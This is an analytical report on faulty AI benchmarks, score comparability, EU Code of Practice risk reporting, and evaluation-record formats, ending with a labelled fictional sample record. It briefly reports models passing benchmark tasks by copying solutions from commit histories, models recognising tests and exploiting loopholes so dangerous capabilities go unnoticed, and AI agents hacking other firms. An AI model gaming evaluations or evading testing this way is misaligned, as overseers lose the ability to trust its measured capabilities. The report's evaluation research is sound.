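Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and 20 of them are impossible to pass. A model that solves 72 tasks scores 72%, but it has solved 90% of the 80 valid ones. No model can score above 80%. The table compares this with a benchmark in which 20 tasks accept any answer.

| Success on the valid tasks | Score if 20 tasks reject every answer | Score if 20 tasks accept every answer |
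|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 68% |
| 90% | 72% | 92% |
| 95% | 76% | 96% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 99.2% |

A model that improves from 90% to 99% on the valid tasks fails a tenth as many of them, but its score in the middle column rises by only about seven points. On a chart, progress would seem to level off just below 80%, and a forecaster could conclude that the technology was reaching its limit when the invalid tasks were capping the score.

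Scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to level off in the six months before OpenAI's audit, when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model with 80.9% would already have solved about 97% of the other problems.

But the web page *SWE-bench*, which reproduces results from Anthropic, lists a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, above the 83.6% ceiling. The model must therefore have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty problems. Dividing scores by the ceiling cannot be the right correction, because it would give this model 112%. It also fails for SWE-bench Pro, where the best score is 80.3% and the ceiling would be about 70%.

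Models can pass broken tasks by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the published solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the hidden tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models found solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks in the projects' commit histories, which record changes to the code. Other SWE-bench Pro tasks are too lenient because their tests miss incomplete fixes. This was the human reviewers' most common choice of problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

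Opposite faults can also cancel out. If 10 tasks out of 100 reject every answer and 10 accept every answer, a model that solves half of the 80 valid tasks scores 50%, which matches its rate on those tasks. But a model that solves 90% of the valid tasks scores only 82%. To correct such scores, an analyst needs each model's result on each task, which a published percentage doesn't include.

### Scores from two versions on one line

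Suppose one model scores 50% on the old version of a benchmark and a newer model scores 65% on the corrected version. If the correction alone adds eight points to the newer model's score, it accounts for more than half of the apparent 15-point gain. An analyst can measure this effect by running the same models on both versions. Epoch AI has published new FrontierMath scores for a selection of notable models, but an analyst who wants to chart all the older models must either mix versions or leave out those without new scores.

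A change in test conditions can create the same problem without any change to the tasks. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models work on SWE-bench Verified, along with the limits on how much text they can process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart. Someone who added the new scores to previously downloaded data would see a jump in AI progress that February, partly caused by the upgrade.

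The number of tasks also varies. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. The rise from 74.9% for GPT-5 to 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore compares scores on different sets of problems. GPT-5 passed about 357 of its 477 problems. On all 500 it would have scored between 71.5% and 76.1%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted problems it passed, so the six-point gain could be anywhere from about five points to more than nine.

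Epoch AI expects its exclusions to have a very small effect. Leaving out the 16 problems changes GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points. That is reassuring for most comparisons, but a claim that progress has slowed can depend on a few points.

### What happened to the old scores

Epoch AI itself had published a much lower estimate of the error rate in SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 problems that none of five leading systems could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, whereas OpenAI's minimum is 16.4%. In June 2026, four months after OpenAI's audit, their article still had no correction note. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark is labelled "Flawed", but the text below the label still gives the 5 to 10% estimate and doesn't mention OpenAI's count.

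The best-known official assessment that used the old scores is the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which had guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It came out in the same month as OpenAI's audit and charts scores on SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and two other benchmarks up to November 2025. It seems to have no erratum about either correction. The report warns that many evaluations are outdated or contaminated, and it calls itself a static snapshot, but readers can't work out from such a general warning which lines on the chart are too low, or by how much.

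The report also cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The revision makes it unclear what these forecasts mean. If a third of those problems had answer keys that rejected the correct answer, a model that answered every problem correctly would have scored only about 67%, so the 75% forecast could come true only on the corrected version. The experts were presumably thinking of sound problems, which makes the new version the fairer test of their forecast, but anyone who checks it will have to state which version they used.

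An archived copy of the record behind Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) lists 11 June as the date the site last retrieved the scores. Epoch AI released the corrected version the next day. A reader who compares the two dates can therefore tell that this copy has the old scores. The record also gives an update interval of 31 days, so the live chart may have changed soon afterwards.

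The data for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* include scores on the old FrontierMath, and Epoch AI doesn't seem to have announced whether it has replaced them with the new scores. Because Epoch AI calculates the index by fitting all the scores together, a correction to one benchmark can slightly change the index value of a model that was never tested on it.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the aim was to monitor AI capabilities and "ground AI safety discussions". It is unclear whether the dashboard has changed since OpenAI's retraction. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of the copied solutions.

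An uncorrected score could do the most harm in a safety decision. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its tests of whether the model can do AI research on its own. OpenAI found the faulty problems among those that models often fail, so a hard subset probably contains a higher proportion of them than the full benchmark does. Unfair tests make a model look less capable than it is, so a company could wrongly conclude that the model is below a danger threshold. Anthropic also ran several tests of its own, which makes it less likely that one faulty benchmark decided the outcome.

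A company can easily correct a figure in its own document. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists changes to the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. One score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% after Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Anyone who opens the current version can see both numbers and the reason for the change. But OpenAI can't add a note like this to the International AI Safety Report, and it has no list of everyone who used the scores.

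### Citations to retracted papers

Scientific journals have a more formal system for withdrawing results, and it also works poorly. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied citations to 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed. Of the 13,252 passages they examined that cited a paper after its retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. People cited the papers in the same way before and after retraction.

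Some of those authors may have finished writing before the retraction appeared, and the rate for benchmark corrections could be different. But a journal publishes a retraction notice, which databases can attach to the paper. A benchmark correction may exist only in a changelog or a blog post, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in the second-to-last paragraph of an article. However, a retraction usually withdraws a whole paper, while most of the tasks in a faulty benchmark may be sound, so an old score can still be useful to someone who knows about the faults.

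### Whether trends and rankings survive

People who used the old scores only for a trend or a ranking may not need to revise their conclusions if the faults affect all models about equally. The ranking on FrontierMath hardly changed, and the direction of the trend probably holds too. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. If a third of the problems had been impossible throughout, the scores on valid problems would have been about 15% and 37.5%. The best score would still have risen by a factor of two and a half, but a forecaster who needed the actual level would have underestimated it by a third.

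The trend on SWE-bench Pro is also too large for the broken tasks alone to explain. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if 30% of the tasks were broken, and the first model passed none of them while the last passed them all, success on the valid tasks would still have risen from 33% to 72%. But this calculation doesn't allow for models that copied or remembered solutions to valid tasks. Copying also makes the ranking less reliable, since only some of the models did it.

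For SWE-bench Verified, the defence fails for the trend that mattered most to forecasters in early 2026. Scores were levelling off near 80%, which faulty tests could have caused even if the models' progress hadn't slowed. The later rise to 93.9% doesn't establish how fast the models were improving, because some of it may come from remembered solutions. In the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a co-creator of SWE-bench argues that any model below 93.9% still has room for growth. Its score does have room to rise, but a model could close the gap by remembering more solutions without getting better at programming.

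## Benchmark evidence under the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI can't notify everyone who used a faulty benchmark, but European law requires some of those users to correct their own assessments. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks from these models that can spread widely and affect, for example, public health or safety.

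The EU AI Act does not specify which tests to run. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text with a statement by the chairs, who expected the chapter's duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

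### From a test result to a release decision

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For each risk, a company normally goes through five steps before releasing a model.

| Step | What the company must do | What the Code requires about uncertainty |
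|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, usually with outside testers as well | Tests must be valid and reproducible |
| Model the risk | Work out how the model could lead to harm | Nothing specific |
| Estimate the risk | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm | No interval |
| Decide | Compare the model with risk tiers set in advance | A safety margin |
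| Report | Send the EU's AI Office the results and the reasons for release | An account of the safety margin and of uncertainty about how people will use the model |

The Code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes external validity: the results must be a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can demonstrate rigour with large samples, measures of statistical power, or a record of how the test differs from the real world, but the Code lists these only as examples. Testers must also draw out as much of the model's capability as a relevant attacker could.

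The reporting rules would prevent much of the loss of provenance in the earlier cases. A company must give the AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe how it ran and scored each test and how it prompted the model, so a score alone, such as "65% on GPQA Diamond", would not be enough. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release.

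The company must also update its report if new developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted" and so weaken its case that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified could trigger this duty for a company whose safety case relied on the benchmark. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. The Code doesn't require forecasters or other outsiders who reused the company's figures to update their own work.

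### Where the interval can disappear

The third step is the weakest because the Code allows an estimate of risk to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Its first example is a single word such as "moderate". A company can therefore test a model carefully and still report the risk without a range. The Code doesn't define "moderate", so two companies may use the word for different levels of risk.

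Suppose a company calls the risk moderate if AI makes novices between 1.25 and 2 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced a pooled estimate of 1.42, which would count as moderate. But the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a reduction in success or an increase well above the moderate range. A much larger trial with an interval of 1.3 to 1.6 would receive the same rating.

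Another of the Code's examples multiplies a range of probabilities by a range of damage in euros. Each range may be only the width of a category, though it looks like an uncertainty interval. An estimate of 2% belongs in the 1–5% category even if the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.2% to 10%.

The Code is stricter about forecasts than about risk estimates. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and justify that estimate with its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties", a phrase that does not appear in the rules for risk estimates.

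The safety margin is supposed to reintroduce the uncertainty when the company makes its decision. It must allow for the chance that testers failed to elicit all of the model's capabilities, and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. But the Code gives no method for setting the margin's size. Companies must also define their tiers by what a model can do, and they may leave the risk estimate out of the definition. The "moderate" estimate could then have little influence on the release, although the company must take it into account.

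The AI Office can recover much of what the rating leaves out, because it receives the test results and can ask for more. The public usually can't, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A risk modeller outside the AI Office may therefore have only the rating.

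Under the Code, a comparison of benchmark scores helps decide whether a company must use outside testers. The company can skip them if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".

If a new model is only as capable as the model it is compared with, it would still score higher on at least one of five independent benchmarks about 97% of the time by chance (1 − 0.5⁵). A rule with no tolerance would therefore almost never exempt it, but a generous tolerance would exempt models that really are more capable. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which makes exemption harder, but it does not specify the size of the tolerance or the margin.

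### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, test models itself and require companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but it describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice".

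Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

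In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. A month later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. The Commission does not seem to have fined a model provider under the Act yet, so it is unclear whether it would accept a rating of "moderate" on its own.

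### Turning benchmark items into grades

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public rating system around the Code's four risks. Their dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index, scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour, and correspond to 15 grades from F- to A+. Each item goes through three stages:

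1. The model answers the item as published. This result serves only for comparison, because the model may have seen the item in training.
2. The model answers four variations: a paraphrase, a version in a more formal or more casual style, a request framed differently (such as "list the steps"), and a follow-up that asks it to reconsider its first answer.
3. The model meets the same request inside a realistic job, with instructions, documents and earlier conversation written by another AI model.

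Some benchmarks have fixed scoring rules, and two AI models separately grade the answers to the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with human graders at 0.78 and 0.79, while two humans agreed with each other at 0.82. These results are reassuring overall, but the check used fewer than 100 answers, and only five were about loss of control.

The average view is the mean of two mean scores, one for the variations and one for the realistic jobs. The worst-case view averages each item's lowest score across both stages. Every model scores 14 to 37 points lower in the worst-case view, and some models change rank.

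| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 79.72 | 57.95 |
| Grok 4.5 | 77.41 | 59.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 |

GLM 5.2 is ahead of Grok 4.5 on average but behind it in the worst case. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are nearly level on average but more than 14 points apart in the worst case. The published table has no uncertainty intervals, but even without them, a lead of 0.07 points is surely too small to be meaningful.

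Suppose one model answers safely 90% of the time, at random, while another always handles the same 90 of 100 items safely and always fails the other ten. Both average 90%. If each item has five versions and counts as safe only when all five answers are safe, the first model scores about 59% (0.9⁵) and the second still scores 90%. This worst-case score therefore penalises inconsistency. It is a better guide than the average to what an attacker could get by rephrasing a request until something works, but it depends on the number of versions. With ten, the first model would score about 35%.

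The average also reflects a choice to give the single realistic job as much weight as the four variations together. With this weighting, Gemini 3.6 Flash leads Gemma 4 31B by 73.7 to 72.4. If all five versions counted equally, Gemma would lead by 76.1 to 74.6.

Rewriting an item can change what it tests. A human checker judged that 80 of 96 sampled rewrites still tested the same harm as the original, but only four of the eight paraphrases of manipulation items did. This problem affects worst-case scores more than averages, because one bad rewrite can determine an item's worst-case score but is only one of several values in its average.

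### Tracing a grade back to its tests

A user who clicks on a risk sees the benchmarks behind the grade, each with a one-sentence description and a link to its source. In the paper's example dashboard, Google has a B- for CBRN risks, with a score of 60.9. This is the average of 97.2 on HarmBench, which consists of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and 24.6 on SOSBench, whose requests are specific enough to be useful in practice. Google's models refuse the direct requests but often answer the specific ones, which a user could not tell from the B- alone.

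Tracing also shows that some of the evidence is weak. The loss-of-control grade, which makes up a quarter of the overall score, comes from one benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or survival. The manipulation grade averages eleven tests, including one that asks for a nationality's role models and one that measures agreement with authoritarian statements. Those two tests reveal something about a model's opinions, but they don't measure whether it strategically distorts people's behaviour or beliefs, which is how the Code defines harmful manipulation.

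Most of the tests also measure whether a model is willing to help, whereas the Code's tiers depend on what a model is able to do. One cybercrime benchmark checks whether the model agrees to a job it has no tools to carry out. Emmerson and colleagues therefore let users add a measure of capability:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on an index from the ranking company Artificial Analysis, and w is a weight from 0 to 1 that the user sets with a slider. Suppose a strong model has s = 80 and c = 50, and a weak one has s = 60 and c = 10. At w = 0, the strong model looks safer, by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5, the weak model looks safer, by about 73 to 63. The order changes at a weight of about 0.33. Adjusting for capability is sensible, since a weak model's willingness to help matters less, but the data do not determine the right weight.

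Emmerson and colleagues write that the dashboard does not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance. They add that the results will go out of date and that experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong to which risk. Their code and data are public, so others can change how benchmarks are matched to risks and rerun the tests.

### "About half an hour" in the International AI Safety Report

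Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter and leads the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also warn that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Companies are therefore basing important release decisions partly on tests whose validity has become harder to judge.

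A summary for policymakers can omit a figure's source and success rate, as the report does with a less alarming figure. According to its list, AI agents can "reliably complete" some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The figure closely matches METR's 80% time horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. If its curve was as steep as that of Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon was about 29 minutes.

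The summary preserves more detail than most news reports do. It makes clear that the half hour is how long theیwork would take a human rather than the AI, that the work is coding, and that only some tasks qualify. But if the figure is METR's, the summary has replaced "80% of the time" with "reliably", a word few employers would use for a programmer who failed one task in five. It also omits the uncertainty interval. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was proportionally as uncertain as its 50% horizon, the true value could be anywhere from 11 minutes to two hours.

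Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month the report came out. METR's corrected estimate for the model is about 12 hours, 24 times the report's figure of half an hour. The newer model accounts for a factor of only about 2.5, and the change in success rate from 80% to 50% accounts for the remaining factor of about ten. Because the success rate is missing, a careful official who compared the two figures might conclude that the report was badly out of date.

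### Should officials get a simple rating?

The practical argument for simple ratings is that officials must make decisions and cannot read every test log. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Waiting for better evidence may also leave people exposed to serious harm, though acting early may lock in measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

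A verbal description can also be less misleading than a number. Answers to the later survey of epidemic risk varied widely, so the median of 0.3% suggests more precision than they had. Describing the risk as "low but very uncertain" would avoid this.

One argument against ratings is that they hide how close a result is to the next category. Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, below its limit of 2.8, and reporting only "acceptable" would have left out the reason for the extra safeguards. People also seem to understand a rating better than its limits. In Emmerson and colleagues' survey of 21 dashboard users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not. The sample was small, and users reported their own understanding, which may have been worse than they believed.

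Both sides can get what they want while keeping ratings and test logs. Emmerson and colleagues offer grades that link directly to the evidence, which helps readers who have time to check it. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Verification would help with wrong or selective results, which a dashboard cannot detect if it relies on the companies' own figures.

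Even with verification, officials would still see only the word "moderate". Companies could easily improve on this by including the uncertainty in the rating, as in "moderate, but the evidence does not exclude high". Officials could read that almost as quickly as a single word, and it would help them judge when to check the test logs. The Code already allows estimates in "other adequate formats", so companies could do this without waiting for a rule change.

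## Formats for recording how a result was obtained

An official can check a test log only if someone has kept one that others can read. Testers publish results in leaderboards, papers, blog posts and program logs, mostly in incompatible formats. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose one format for all of them in *Every Eval Ever* and run a public database of results that use it. Other groups have published guidance on what testers should record. The main weakness of these efforts so far is that most of the requested information is missing.

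### One record for each test run

*Every Eval Ever* uses the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Testers ran it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, using different software to ask and mark the questions. The model scored 63.7 with HELM and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness. This gap of almost 15 points is larger than the one between the two GPQA scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

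In the new format, each test run gets its own record, a text file in JSON, which both people and programs can read. The information is in five blocks:

1. Source: who ran the test (the model's developer, an independent party or the person submitting the record), and whether the contributor ran it or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
2. Model: the model's name and whether the tester used it through a company's servers or ran it locally, since the same model can give different answers on different systems.
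3. Configuration: settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
4. Results: the score, any standard error or interval, and whether higher or lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good for toxicity but poor for the share of programming tasks solved.
5. Individual answers: an optional second file with every question, the model's answer and the mark.

The database can hold both LLaMA scores as valid records, and its maintainers don't decide which is correct. Each record lists the software used, so a reader comparing them can see a likely reason for the gap.

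If a contributor doesn't know the temperature, the record shows it as missing. If a program filled in a default value instead, the false setting would look as reliable as a real one, and an analyst might wrongly use it to explain a difference between two scores.

The format also has separate fields for the test date and the record's creation date, but it requires only the second. A score from a 2023 test copied into the database in 2026 may therefore have only the 2026 date, and a forecaster who plotted it by that date would place it three years too late.

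### Corrections and retractions

Nobody can change a record once the database has accepted it. If a forecaster used a score of 62% and someone later changed the record to 58%, the forecast would no longer match its source, and a reader couldn't tell whether the forecaster had miscopied the score or the record had changed.

Batzner and colleagues propose a different way to handle errors. For a small correction, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If a score should never have been included, the maintainers keep its record but mark it as retracted and give a reason. When people disagree about a result, for instance because a leaderboard used outdated software, the maintainers mark it as disputed and link to the discussion.

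These rules are largely untested, because nobody had yet disputed a record when the paper came out. Like retraction notices in journals, they also help only people who go back to the source. If the analyst kept the record's identifier next to the score, a computer can check for a retraction mark automatically, which it can't easily do with a correction in a blog post.

### Mostly empty fields

By 4 May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The number of models is probably too high. The paper's list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 runs) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604 runs), and an entry for "Human" (545 runs). Two models share the Claude 3.5 Sonnet name, and neither spelling shows which one the testers used.

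The next table shows how often records include some of the main fields. It averages over the 31 formats, giving each the same weight.

| Field | Share of records with the field |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the score | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

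The number of samples matters because a reader can use it to estimate a missing interval. For a share of correct answers p on n questions, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.5 points on 1,000. A reader who has neither the confidence interval nor the number of questions can't tell these two cases apart.

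Giving each format the same weight makes the reporting look better than it is. With that weighting, 27% of results name the platform, but only about 1% do when every result counts equally. More than 70% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, so the reporting habits of academic papers dominate the database.

The optional file of individual answers can expose errors that are not visible in a total score. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with HELM's published ones. On a benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same item, both runs had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but none of the questions were the same. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the product pairs in a different order before the program drew its random sample.

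On a reasoning benchmark, the model Pythia-6.9B scored zero in HELM's published run and got a low score above zero in the new run. The records showed that all the published answers were blank but not why, so the researchers had to read more detailed logs. Those logs showed that every answer had started with a line break, and that the software cut off each answer at its first line break.

### Evaluation Cards

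A policymaker is unlikely to read JSON files. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines records from *Every Eval Ever* with descriptions of the benchmarks and data about the models. For each score, a reader can check whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score, and whether results from other setups or testers differ from it by more than 5%.

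The site also traces broad claims to particular tests. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, in results from Artificial Analysis. To group results, the site must first match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". This matching needs care because "gpt-4-0613" refers to a particular release from June 2023, and the other two names might not.

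Readers can choose between two views of the same data. The research view lists the missing settings, while the summary view has sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Unlike the Systemic Risk Index, the site gives no letter grades, which is sensible because readers could easily mistake a documentation grade for a safety grade.

Ghosh and colleagues used the site to analyse about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one of the settings needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of cases, and the temperature was missing in 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, no result included the plan the agent followed or the limits on its run. These details can greatly affect scores. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on a benchmark of reproducing research when run through the program Claude Code,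 but 42.2% through another program, CORE-Agent.

The benchmark descriptions were incomplete too, with the median benchmark filling about three of 28 fields (10.7%). In 180 cases where both a developer and an independent tester had reported a score, the independent testers' results included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' results included none. Developers may have published settings that nobody copied into the database, so the real difference is probably smaller.

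Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA result, which a second tester checked, is unusual. Among the pairs with more than one reporting party, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. Ghosh and colleagues found that the figure was 51.9% among the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported results on the same metric. The threshold is not adjusted for chance, so a difference of three answers could cross it on a 50-question test. A four-point gap on 5,000 questions would go unmarked, although it would almost certainly not be due to chance.

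### STREAM for chemical and biological tests

A record of the model's settings, such as temperature, doesn't explain why a virology exam result should affect a decision to release the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the complete version.

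Developers must name the threat that the test is meant to help assess and explain which scores, if any, would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. They must also provide a sample question, the number of questions, how answers were marked, the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. Other criteria cover the uncertainty, the number of runs, a comparison with human performance, and the evidence that would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

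STREAM requires all of this to be in one document. If the human scores appear only in the benchmark's original paper, the developer gets no credit for them. This rule helps risk modellers, who may have only the developer's report. But STREAM assesses the reporting, not the quality of the test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. None of the three included a sample question or a full account of how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model.

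All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but no human scores, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. A reader needed both to tell whether a model was clearly better than the experts.

The record should also include the question format, as OpenAI's results show. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A forecaster who saw only OpenAI's scores could conclude that there had been no progress.

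All three reports came out before STREAM, so the low marks are not evidence that the companies ignored it. Reed and colleagues helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that other people might reasonably score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and took comments on it until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to acknowledge non-technical users of the results, which increasingly inform insurance and regulatory compliance.

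The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, built on the draft in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to define what they want to measure before they start, compare automated marking with human marking on a sample, and record each prompt change and its effect on the score.

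The advice about prompts guards against the common mistake of reporting the best score without saying how many prompts were tried. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, and the scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of three points. The best score will on average be about 5.6 points too high. A reader who knows that 20 prompts were tried can allow for this.

In another NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address the uncertainty itself with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and separates the sources of variation in the scores. NIST illustrates the method with 22 models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and reports that in many cases the method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Outsiders can apply this kind of analysis only if testers share the results for individual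 questions, which is a strong argument for the optional fifth block in *Every Eval Ever*.

Nobody seems to have measured how many testers follow the guidance from NIST or the network.

### A sample record

The following record shows an invented result in a shortened version of the *Every Eval Ever* format. A fictional company, Examplelab, tested its model Heron 2 on LabFix, a fictional exam of 200 questions about failed laboratory experiments. Someone else copied the result from the company's report.

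```json
{
  "evaluation_id": "labfix/examplelab/heron-2-2026-05-14/1781000000",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-05-20",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1781000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "model_info": {"id": "examplelab/heron-2-2026-05-14"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "LabFix",
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false},
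    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.62,
      "uncertainty": {"standard_error": 0.034, "num_samples": 200}
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"max_tokens": 4096},
      "additional_details": {"temperature": "not reported"}
    }
  }]
}
```

A risk modeller who wants to use the 0.62 would find answers to only some of the important questions.

| Question | Answer from the record |
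|---|---|
| Which model was it? | Heron 2, version of 14 May 2026 |
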